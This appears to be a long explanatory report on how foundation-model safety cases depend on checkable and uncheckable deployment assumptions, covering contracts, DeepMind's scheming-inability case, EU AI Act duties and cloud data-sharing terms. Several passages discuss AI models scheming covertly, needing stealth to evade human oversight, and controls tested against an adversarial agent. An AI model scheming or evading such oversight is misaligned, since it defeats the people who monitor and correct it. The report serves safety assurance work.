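# Checkable and uncheckable deployment assumptions for foundation models

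## Why a model's safety claim depends on how others deploy it

A foundation model is a large AI model trained for general use, which other organisations build into their own products and work. For example, a bank may use one for customer-service chat, a hospital to summarise notes, and a software firm to write code. The provider is the organisation that develops the model and makes it available to others. The deployer is the business or public body that builds the model into its own product or work. The end user is the person who uses the deployer's product, and the provider often doesn't know who that is.

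Deployers change a model's behaviour without modifying the model itself. They write a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before every conversation. They choose sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each next word is. They switch safeguards on or off, such as filters that screen requests and answers, monitors that flag suspicious accounts, and rules about which actions need a person's approval. Many also connect the model to their own documents and software tools. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), all this shapes behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess a model's safety apart from the system around it.

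A provider that wants to show its model is safe has to argue about products it did not build. Such arguments usually take the form of a safety case, which documents the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Interest in safety cases grew after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, and they later became common for medical devices and road vehicles (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024, *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*).

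*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for making a safety case for advanced AI. The third is to justify the deployment assumptions, which are the statements about how and where the model is used that must be true for the safety claim to hold. One of its examples is that companies allowed to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) will follow the terms of service, so the safety claim depends on how those companies behave. The paragraph on this step works through a different example, the theft of model weights, where outside auditors can test the provider's security by attacking it. It offers no comparable test of whether the companies will follow the terms.

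### The assume-guarantee contract

Engineers who build systems from other people's parts met this problem long ago. They express it as an assume-guarantee contract, a pair of statements (A, G) in which the component guarantees G if its setting satisfies the assumption A. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) notes that the idea has had several names, including "design by contract", which Meyer used for software libraries.

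*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies contracts to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. In its example, an agent handles refunds. The assumption, A, is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information. The guarantee, G, is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A component is a valid implementation of the contract if each of its behaviours either satisfies G or falls outside A, which is the logical statement A ⇒ G. An environment is valid if all of its behaviours satisfy A.

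Suppose the true limit is $50 and the agent pays out $500. If the policy service reported the limit correctly, the agent has broken its contract. If the service wrongly reported $5,000, assumption A has failed, and the agent has kept its contract whatever it does next. The money is lost in both cases, so Xiao and colleagues have their monitor block the agent's action whether an assumption fails or a guarantee is violated, but return a different verdict for each. The monitor can test only what passes through the agent's interface (tool calls and their results, inputs and outputs, permissions, and counters), so it cannot check assumptions about anything else.

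Whoever writes the contract may be tempted to add assumptions, because the more A demands, the easier G is to keep. But those added demands also make G less valuable to a deployer. Engineers compare contracts by refinement. As *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines it, one contract refines another if it assumes no more and still meets every requirement of the other. By that measure, a provider does not improve its safety claim by adding conditions until the claim is true.

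Contracts are useful mainly because one component's guarantee can satisfy another's assumption, which lets the people responsible for each component work separately. McGeorge and Glomsrud, of the assurance company DNV, divide the work into arguments that each component meets its guarantee if its assumptions hold, and arguments that the guarantee on one side of each link implies the assumption on the other.

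The argument linking one component's guarantee to another's assumption is easy to skip. Suppose a provider's contract guarantees that the model's answers are suitable for end users if all of them are adults. The deployer's sign-up service has its own contract, which guarantees that only adults get accounts if identity documents are genuine. This doesn't ensure that only adults use the product, because an adult can hand the phone to a child, so the deployer needs something more to close the gap. Even then, the claim that the answers are suitable depends on the documents being genuine, which remains an assumption unless another component guarantees it.

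*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of a component in industrial machinery that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. If the component relies on an infrared camera, it assumes that the worker's body heat is detectable through their clothing. No other component can guarantee this, so the assumption becomes a limit on use, such as a restriction on what workers may wear. A factory can enforce a dress code because the workers are on its premises, but a model provider lacks that kind of control over the thousands of companies that run its model inside their products.

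Nor can a provider promise G outright, since the same model can answer the same request differently on different occasions. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use a weaker contract: when A holds, G holds with probability p. They illustrate it with a care robot that visits residents' rooms. One layer of checks compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the rules of the home. A second decides whether the present surroundings are ones in which the robot may act at all. A third controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption, so the chance that the whole run is safe is a product:

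P(safe) = P(first holds) × P(second holds, given the first) × P(third holds, given both)

If only the three separate probabilities are known, the chance of a safe run is still at least their sum minus 2. This lower bound is 0.97 for three layers at 0.99, but only 0.70 for three at 0.90. It holds even if the layers' failures are correlated, as they may be when several layers use the same language model.

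When the provider updates the model, someone has to estimate the probabilities again from new runs. The probability p covers only runs in which the assumption A holds, so the risk figure has to account separately for doubt about whether A holds. In the classical form, the guarantee G no longer applies if A is broken. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer a rule under which a small breach of A weakens G only in proportion. That requires a way to measure the distance between behaviours, and they concede that none yet exists for the meanings a language model handles.

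### A safety case that did not travel

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is, where it is running and who is watching. It offered the model's results on test tasks as evidence that the model did not have both.

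Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on a DeepMind safety case. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), calls the case unusually explicit by the standards of the field but finds that it left out most of what a reader would need to tell where it applies. DeepMind had limited the case to "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. The phrase might cover one laboratory or all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. The case also contained no model of the system, so the reviewers could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory and filters. Nor did it define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply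 a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

The most important unstated condition was oversight, because a model needs stealth only if someone is watching. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human employees from doing severe damage, and that an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers found that this premise rested on a short paragraph of analogy, without formal threat modelling or worked cases.

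The reviewers' counter-examples are less decisive than they look. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Both were accidents, so they show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, but not that a model could plant one on purpose. The Knight Capital loss also falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Their complaint about missing evidence is still valid without these examples. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything or had published it as research, and the reviewers judged it by the stricter standard of a deployment decision.

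Clymer and colleagues distinguish inability arguments, which hold in any realistic setting, even on servers that nobody monitors, from control arguments, which hold only while certain measures are in place. DeepMind presented its case as an inability argument, but the need for stealth makes it depend on measures around the model, as a control argument does.

### The RobotCorp trial

The difficulty this creates for a deployer became clearer when another team tried to use the case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write product software. The team picked that model because it already had DeepMind's case, and asked whether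 RobotCorp could treat the case as a component safety case, meaning a safety argument that comes with a bought-in part and fits into the buyer's own. Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield worked on both papers, so the trial is more a continuation of the review than an independent check on it.

Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy role-played the decision over 12 weeks, supported by a team leader and the developer of the method under test. They took the roles of the domain expert who builds the safety argument and the decision-maker who must understand it well enough to be accountable for the outcome. The main purpose was to test a way to assess that understanding. Early on, they found that DeepMind's case was difficult to reuse, and this changed the direction of the rest of the work.

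| | DeepMind's case | What RobotCorp needed |
|---|---|---|
| Place of use | Inside Google, teams unspecified | RobotCorp's product development team |
| Harm to rule out | "Severe harm", read by the reviewers as above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties | A loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty |
| Oversight | Google's own, without details | Whatever RobotCorp builds |
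| The system | Unclear whether it includes tools, memory and filters | A named model version, scaffold and set of permissions |

A scaffold is the software around a model that turns its outputs into actions. The second row shows a hundredfold difference in money alone, but the difference in the third row did the most damage. As Barrett and colleagues put it, a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". In contract terms, DeepMind's guarantee (G) depended on an assumption (A) that only Google could satisfy.

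In response, the team kept the same model but narrowed the plan from general use across RobotCorp to a coding agent for product developers. It widened the system under assessment to include the software development process and the robots' physical protections, such as force limits that no code can override. The assessment still excluded the model as supplied, and RobotCorp would vouch only for its own configured instance. The team also replaced the decision on whether to deploy with a project review of whether to keep paying for controls and evidence.

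The team also dropped the inherited premise about oversight. Nobody could prove it wrong because it contained no quantity and no measurement bore on it, and the team concluded that it gave no protection for the same reason. They replaced it with a testable claim. RobotCorp would plant harmful code changes among the ordinary ones, and its checks would have to stop at least a set proportion of them before they entered the product, with a false-alarm rate the developers could tolerate. The test assumes an adversary who writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and knows the whole review process. Four of the ten recorded objections to the oversight argument no longer applied, because they attacked the idea that a human reviewer can outwit the agent.

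The new claim holds for one combination of model version, scaffold and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but not merge it until RobotCorp has repeated the tests.

None of this shows that the controls would work. The team didn't specify what proportion of planted changes had to be caught, and it marked the evidence for each oversight control as still to be gathered. It also listed its top-level target, a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months, as a figure without a derivation. The trial is better evidence of how much a deployer has to design for itself when the provider's safety case doesn't extend beyond the provider's own operations.

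Barrett and colleagues therefore ask providers to ship each frontier model with a component safety case that includes its safety application conditions. These are the assumptions of use under which the safety claim holds and the duties placed on whoever builds the model into a system. They also want a description of how the model fails, and capability results tied to an identified configuration. Suppliers in other industries already work this way, with safety manuals under the industrial standard IEC 61508 and stated assumptions of use for car parts under ISO 26262. According to Barrett and colleagues, developers of frontier models do not yet supply such cases.

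An inability case that assumes nothing about oversight would spare deployers much of this work. The team expects such cases to stop being possible for the most capable models, and knows of no case that argues that a model has good intentions in every setting. The remaining cases hold only under certain conditions, and these cases have their own difficulties. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) points out that analysing safety where a model is used requires knowledge of the design, which the buyer of a foundation model seldom has. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats combining evidence about components into a claim about the whole system as the central scientific problem still to be solved. It also identifies a practical benefit of contracts, which is that after a model update, only the affected contracts would need new evidence.

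Even if a provider published its conditions in full, someone would still have to check whether a given deployment met them, and the argument itself can't settle that, however careful it is. A proof ties a system to a model of it, "never the model to the world", as *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) puts it. A provider can read some conditions from its own request records and check others in part, but no record directly shows whether the rest hold. Which conditions can anyone check, and what happens to a safety argument that depends on the others?

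## Writing assumptions down and sorting them by what could be observed

Someone has to list the conditions behind a safety case before anyone can check them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) puts this list in the case's scope, which describes the system, including its safeguards and who has access to it, and states the assumptions under which the argument holds. The paper sketches an example in which anyone with a free online account can use the model. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding, and for further training that uses more than a tenth of the original training compute. The developer must write a new case once those margins run out.

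The conditions in that example differ greatly in how anyone would notice a breach. A developer that hosts the model knows how much further training it has had. The developer knows much less about prompting, because a deployer can find a better prompt without telling anyone. Checking the date is enough to tell when the year is over, but not whether a year's worth of improvement arrived in four months.

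One way to find the assumptions is to draw the system's boundary and look at what lies just outside it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish between what a case assures, what it relies on without assuring, and what is out of scope. They also want the case to record how the system can change during the period the safety claim covers. In the RobotCorp trial, the things relied on without being assured were the Gemini 2.5 agent as supplied, the internet and wider network, the company's corporate functions, the legal and regulatory environment, and the decision-maker. Each entry involves at least one assumption. Relying on corporate functions, for instance, might mean assuming that the IT department removes an engineer's access on the day they leave. Whoever drafts the list can ask what must be true of each entry for the argument to hold.

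The list should also include the conditions under which the assumptions stop being good enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends stating validity boundaries, which are the model versions, deployment contexts and capability levels beyond which the case no longer holds. It also recommends re-evaluation triggers, which are events that require someone to reassess the case, such as a model update or new intelligence about threats. Without reassessment, the case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They argue that a safety case has to develop alongside the system until the system is retired, and that much of the work on frontier AI has treated the case as a justification produced at deployment.

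### Four questions for each assumption

An assessor can put the same four questions to every assumption on the list:

1. What would look different if it were false?
2. Who could see the difference?
3. When could they see it?
4. Could the party under scrutiny fake the evidence?

Whoever runs the model can check a limit on temperature, the sampling setting for randomness, before the model produces any output. If the limit is 0.3 and a deployer breaks it, the request they receive contains a higher number. The deployer can't disguise this by writing 0.3 in the request, because the model would then run at 0.3.

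A deployer might promise not to use the model's answers for a second purpose. The requests look the same whether or not the deployer keeps that promise. A breach would show up only in the deployer's other systems, perhaps months later, and the provider's only evidence may be the deployer's own written statement.

The question of whether a record can be faked is easy to skip, but it separates these two cases better than the other questions do. A record is hard to fake when it also controls the behaviour in question, as a temperature value does, and easy to fake when it only describes something it doesn't control, as a ticked box next to "I am over 18" does.

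How useful a check is depends on when it reveals a breach. If the breach is visible before the answer goes out, the party running the model can block the request. If it becomes visible a month later, someone can still correct the safety case, but a user may already have been harmed. It also matters who can see the breach, because evidence visible only to the deployer is of little use to the provider until the deployer gives someone access. How much the provider can see varies with the deployment. It sees more through its own API than through a cloud marketplace, and least when the deployer runs the weights itself.

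The answers sort the assumptions into three groups. Configuration assumptions are checkable because a breach shows up in individual requests, someone other than the deployer can see it, and no one can fake the record without also changing the behaviour. User-population assumptions are partly checkable. A breach leaves traces, such as sign-up records or the way people write, but the deployer or the users hold the best evidence and can falsify it with some effort. Input-distribution and deployer-intent assumptions are not directly checkable, though an assessor may still be able to infer something about them. A shift in the kinds of questions users ask does not show in any single request, and a deployer's purpose may not show in the requests at all.

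The assumptions are grouped by what someone could observe, whether or not anyone does. The groups don't rank the assumptions by importance, and an argument may depend most on a condition that no record shows.

### The health assistant

In this invented example, a company builds an assistant that answers adults' questions about symptoms, medicines and test results. It buys access to the model through a cloud marketplace, where a cloud company runs the model. The provider claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the assistant's answers would put a user in danger.

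The provider got this figure by running test questions, written as adults would ask them, through one version of the model. It set the temperature to 0.3, included text in the system prompt telling users with emergency symptoms to call an ambulance, and turned on a safety classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. Most of the assumptions come from this procedure, since each feature of the test could differ in real use. The rest come from the limits of the claim. The claim covers only general information, so the provider is assuming that nobody uses the answers to measure out medicine. It also covers only danger from wrong answers, which excludes cases where an insurer uses a correct answer against the person who asked.

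| Assumption | What differs if it is false | Who could see it, and when | Could the deployer fake it? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model version answers every request | Another version answers | Whoever runs the model, at each request | Hardly | Configuration: checkable |
| Temperature is at most 0.3 | The request carries a higher value | Whoever runs the model, at each request | No | Configuration: checkable |
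| The system prompt contains the emergency-referral text | The text is absent or altered | Whoever runs the model, at each request | Only by adding text that cancels it | Configuration: checkable |
| The safety classifier is on | Requests or answers pass unscreened | Whoever runs the classifier, at each request | Only if the deployer runs it | Configuration: checkable |
| Users are adults | Children open or borrow accounts | The deployer, at sign-up and sometimes later | Yes, and so can users | User population: partly checkable |
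| Users do not rely on it for dosing | People take doses it suggested | Readers of the conversations see dosing questions; only users know what they took | Yes, by withholding conversations | User population: partly checkable |
| Questions resemble the test set | The mix of questions shifts | Anyone with a large sample, after days or weeks | Yes, by choosing the sample | Input distribution: not directly checkable |
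| The deployer does not use answers to refuse insurance | Insurance decisions change, but requests do not | The deployer's staff, or perhaps a refused applicant, months later | Yes, with a false declaration | Deployer intent: not directly checkable |

Several rows are harder to check than the last column suggests. A search for the emergency-referral text will find it even if a later line tells the model to ignore it, so the check has to cover the whole prompt. The classifier assumption is checkable only while the cloud company or the provider runs the classifier. If the health company runs its own on its own servers, the provider can only take the company's word for it. Checks on the four configuration rows cover only logged requests, so the remaining records would still look perfect if the company sent some of its traffic to a different model elsewhere.

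The row on dosing fits its group least well because it concerns what users do rather than who they are. Anyone who can read the conversation can see a question such as "how much ibuprofen can I take with this?", but they can't see whether the person then followed the answer. The evidence therefore shows only how often users could rely on the assistant for dosing, not how often they do.

### How the wording changes the group

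The group an assumption falls into depends on its wording as well as its subject. Suppose the provider had written that the health company will use the model responsibly. It is hard to say what would look different if this were false, and two honest assessors could read the same logs and disagree. A single log entry is enough to refute "the model answers no request with the classifier off", because that wording names an event, allows no exceptions and implies where to look. Replacing "a low temperature" with "at most 0.3" also makes an assumption easier to check, though the improvement is smaller.

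The new sentence can be checked, but it covers less. The health company could leave the classifier on for every request and still use the model irresponsibly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives an example from automated purchasing. An accurate record that a payment was within budget does not establish that the service charged no additional fees, and the buyer cared about the total cost. A checkable sentence can replace a vague one only if somebody also argues that the checkable condition is enough for safety.

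It is therefore safer to keep the broad assumption on the list, write the checkable parts beneath it and state what they leave out. The provider might write "every account holder has passed an identity check" beneath "users are adults", and the health company's records can support that narrower claim. This still leaves the assumption that the person typing is the account holder. If the provider had deleted the original sentence, the safety case would no longer have included this assumption but would have depended on it just as much.

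The provider could also make the assumption "questions resemble the test set" more precise by stating that, in a random sample of 1,000 questions each month, at most 5% concern topics missing from the test set. Checking this still requires someone with access to the questions to sample them honestly. Even if the topics match, users might ask in another language, or while much more unwell than the people the test writers had in mind.

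Sometimes rewording removes an assumption. Instead of assuming that users do not rely on the assistant for dosing, the provider and the health company could build the assistant never to state a dose. They could test this before launch, and it would then count as a guarantee. The contract would assume less, which engineers count as an improvement under their standard of refinement, but users would have to look for doses on the packet.

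Careless wording can also make an assumption look easier to check than it is. "The classifier is on" describes only a setting, while "the classifier stops dangerous requests" is a claim about performance, and testing it requires examples of dangerous requests, including kinds that nobody has thought of yet. The safety case probably needs both, listed as separate entries so that readers don't mistake evidence that the classifier is on for evidence that it works.

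Some assumptions will still be uncheckable. For these, the questions in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* are which ones the parties accept, who takes responsibility for them and what happens if they fail. In the insurance row, the provider might accept a signed declaration from the health company, with a named director answerable for it and loss of access as the penalty for breaking it. At signing, this makes the assumption more likely to be true only by giving the company a reason to keep its word. It also ensures that someone has consciously accepted the risk.

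### What providers state now

There is little published evidence on how well providers write down their assumptions. The most systematic comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. The study used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

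One criterion is whether a framework clearly outlines the assumptions its assurance processes depend on. Assurance processes are measures against loss of control when a model has dangerous capabilities and ordinary safeguards are not enough. Google DeepMind scored 50%, Meta 25%, and the other ten companies 10% or 0%. DeepMind earned its score by acknowledging that such processes depend on assumptions, for example about the model's propensities, but it did not state those behind any particular process. Meta earned partial credit for conceding that a model's deception could make evaluation results unreliable.

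The criterion does not cover how well providers state their assumptions about deployers. A framework may also be the wrong place to look for them. As Buhl and colleagues point out, a framework is a policy for the whole organisation, while a safety case concerns one system, and conditions such as a temperature limit belong to the system. Stelling and colleagues scored only published text, so a company with good internal records could still score badly. The texts also keep changing, and Anthropic released a new version of its framework during the study.

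Stelling and colleagues also found that no company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past the safeguards). Without such a threshold, the guarantee is as vague as the assumptions, and a deployer can't tell whether turning off a filter would break the guarantee. Most frameworks also attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions. Almost any conduct is compatible with a condition worded that way, so it fails the test of asking what would look different if it were false.

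### What EU law requires providers to tell deployers

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build those models into AI systems. The Act calls these companies "downstream providers" and reserves "deployer" for whoever uses a finished AI system. The company behind the health assistant could be both. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation should let downstream providers understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal obligations.

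The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the provider intends the model for, the types of system it can go into, the acceptable use policies, the licence, the input and output formats, and information about the training data. No entry covers the conditions under which the provider's safety evidence holds. The annex comes closest to requiring settings when it gives "instructions for use" as an example of the technical means for integrating the model. It does not expressly require the provider to tell the health company that it ran its tests at a temperature of 0.3 with the classifier on.

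The result corresponds poorly to what anyone can check. Statements about intended tasks and acceptable use mostly concern users and purposes, and breaches of these are hard to see. Settings are the easiest conditions to verify, but they have no entry of their own.

Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, the code's transparency chapter is open to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter concerns only the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

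The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) contains a documentation form. In the section on use, the provider links to its acceptable use policy or indicates that none exists. The provider also describes intended or prohibited uses in a recommended 200 words, and suitable or unsuitable types of AI system in up to 300. The form has a field for the assumptions behind the training process, but that information is for the authorities, not downstream companies.

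A more useful provision, outside the form, requires providers that sign the code to answer downstream companies' requests for further information they need to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to their own system. Providers must answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The health company could therefore ask which model version, temperature, system prompt and safeguards the provider used in its tests. The provider might withhold some details as trade secrets, but it would have difficulty answering such a specific request with a link to a usage policy.

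The chapter for the most advanced models comes much closer to a proper list of assumptions. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a provider to justify in a Model Report why the systemic risks are acceptable. The report must give the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain the assumptions about how others will use the model and integrate it into their systems. The provider must update the report if one of those conditions comes about or the model's use changes materially. These conditions and update rules amount to validity boundaries and re-evaluation triggers.

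However, the provider sends this report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The provider has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. A deployer could therefore bring about one of the listed conditions without having seen the list. The report also covers only systemic risks, so it need not mention one user who takes the wrong dose. The provider's knowledge of downstream use is limited too, and the code requires it to document how the model fits into AI systems only as far as it knows.

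The AI Office has had full powers to investigate and enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not roll back any rules already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

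Once those rules apply, some deployers will be entitled to more. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the necessary information, technical access and other help. This duty also applies to general-purpose models released under an open-source licence. Under the amended Act, if a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about known limitations and failure modes and, where relevant, give it technical access for testing.

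One exception matters for assumptions about intent. Suppose an insurer took over the health assistant and used it to assess applicants, which would fall under the Act's high-risk uses. The assistant's original provider would have to give the insurer this information unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn the assistant into a high-risk system. That one sentence about permitted use would release the provider from the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation, but nobody could use it to check whether the insurer had complied.

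## Who can see a deployment: direct API, cloud marketplace, self-hosted weights

The easiest condition to check on the health assistant's list, a temperature of at most 0.3, is easy to check only for whoever runs the model. Who runs it depends on how the deployer gets access. With a direct API, the provider runs the model, and the deployer's software sends every request to the provider's service. In a cloud marketplace, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft runs the provider's model and sells access to it alongside storage and computing. With self-hosted weights, the deployer downloads the numbers that make up the trained model and runs it on machines the deployer controls.

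The table shows who, besides the deployer, can normally read each item when a request arrives.

| Item | Direct API | Cloud marketplace | Self-hosted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, such as temperature | Provider | Cloud company | Nobody |
| System prompt | Provider | Cloud company | Nobody |
| Content of questions and answers | Provider | Cloud company; the provider only if the terms allow it | Nobody |
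| Account identity | Provider | Cloud company; the provider may require some details | Nobody, beyond any details given at download |
| Filters outside the model | Provider, for its own filters | Cloud company, for filters on its own service | Nobody |

"Read" here means that a company's computers process the item. Contracts and access controls separately determine whether an employee may look at it.

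The account row identifies the deployer but not the end users. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells models through a marketplace called Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Request access to models* describes a form that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires first-time Bedrock customers to fill in. Customers give their company's name, website, industry and planned uses, and state whether their users are internal, external or both. They get access as soon as they submit the form, before anyone has had time to check their answers. Customers who send their requests to a newer Bedrock address, bedrock-mantle, don't have to fill in the form.

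Filters are the hardest part of a deployment to check from outside. If the health company screened questions on its own servers before sending them to the model, the party running the model would see no dangerous questions and couldn't tell whether a filter had removed them or nobody had asked any. AWS can tell whether a request passed through Guardrails, Bedrock's filtering feature, but not what the health company does before or after.

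Who bills the customer is not a reliable way to tell which deployment channel they use. According to AWS (2026), customers can reach Claude through Bedrock or through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and AWS bills for. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Anthropic handles stored data on Claude Platform on AWS as it does on its own API, so for checking assumptions the platform is a direct API. A safety case that gives the channel only as "AWS" does not show whether Anthropic can read the system prompt.

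Even the model version that answers a request can differ from the one the deployer chose. AWS told its customers that when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic's safeguards passed harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the health assistant had run on Fable 5, some of its riskiest questions could have gone to a model that its safety figure didn't cover. The assumption that the tested version answers every request would have failed without the deployer changing anything. The bill would have shown the switch, because AWS charged Opus prices for those answers.

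### What zero data retention leaves behind

Many businesses ask for zero data retention, under which the company running the model does not store prompts and answers after answering the request. The company can still analyse them before discarding them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes.

Settings such as the temperature and system prompt can still be checked when a request arrives, because the check needs no stored data.

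Under zero data retention, there may be no record to check later. Suppose a user complains in March about a dangerous answer from January. The model's operator can't look up whether the system prompt included the emergency-referral text that day. The health company may have kept its own logs, but it is also the party under scrutiny. At best, the operator can show that a rule requiring the text was in force in January and that its servers rejected requests without it.

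One remedy would be for the operator to store the result of the check instead of the request, such as a line recording that a request passed version 4 of the rule at a given time. Whether a contract allows this depends on how it defines customer data. OpenAI treats customer content separately from "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics and billing. A record of a passed check looks more like system data, although OpenAI doesn't list such records among its examples.

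Zero data retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review them. Some features, such as stored conversations and batch jobs, may still keep data because they can't work without it. An assessor therefore needs to know which features a deployer uses as well as whether the setting is on.

Even when a company keeps data, that data may not include settings. AWS and Anthropic both describe what they retain as prompts and outputs. A system prompt is presumably part of the prompt, but neither company mentions temperature, so a 30-day log may not be enough to verify past temperatures.

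### How access to Bedrock data changed in 2026

Before June 2026, Anthropic could see almost nothing about how Bedrock customers used its models. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Bedrock neither stored prompts and outputs nor shared them with providers. AWS ran each provider's models in a dedicated account that the provider couldn't enter. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that these terms applied to every earlier model on Bedrock and that the service passed many customers' legal and procurement reviews because of them. Anthropic therefore couldn't check a configuration assumption that its safety claims might depend on, although AWS could have checked it on any request.

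That changed on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards and Mythos is available only to approved partners. Bedrock customers could use either model only in provider_data_share mode. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* said AWS would share prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which would keep them for up to 30 days for trust and safety purposes. Anthropic also required human review. AWS warned customers in its launch post that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

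Customers objected at once. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that Bedrock's entire value had been its neutral position between companies and model providers. He also complained about the lack of warning, since anyone with a suitable access key could turn on sharing for a whole account before the customer's security team had heard of the option. InfoQ quoted a German practitioner who called the change a deal breaker, and a customer with health data who had the necessary privacy contract with AWS but not with Anthropic.

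Accounts of where the data went conflicted. AWS said in its launch post that the data left the AWS boundary, but promised in a shorter notice that month that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure". Anthropic also said on its help page that retained Bedrock data stays in AWS. Farris suggested that both accounts could be true if the data was stored in AWS and Anthropic's classifiers and approved reviewers read it there. For a safety case, where the data is stored matters less than who has permission to read it.

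On 12 June AWS withdrew both models at Anthropic's request because of a US export control directive. Fable 5 returned to Bedrock on 1 July, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

The terms changed again in September with the release of Fable 5.1, which did not require sharing with Anthropic. AWS instead asked customers to choose a mode called aws_review, in which AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and Amazon staff do the human review. By November, AWS's *Data retention* listed provider_data_share as a legacy mode and stated that Bedrock does not currently share content with model providers, even for customers who still have that mode on.

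A safety case written in June could have cited Anthropic's own review of Bedrock traffic as evidence. By November that claim would have been false, even if the deployer had not changed its model or code.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September, Anthropic announced a further option called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores activity data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

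The design followed consultations with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Many of these customers must follow rules about who may see legal, medical or financial material, so they wanted their own staff to do the review.

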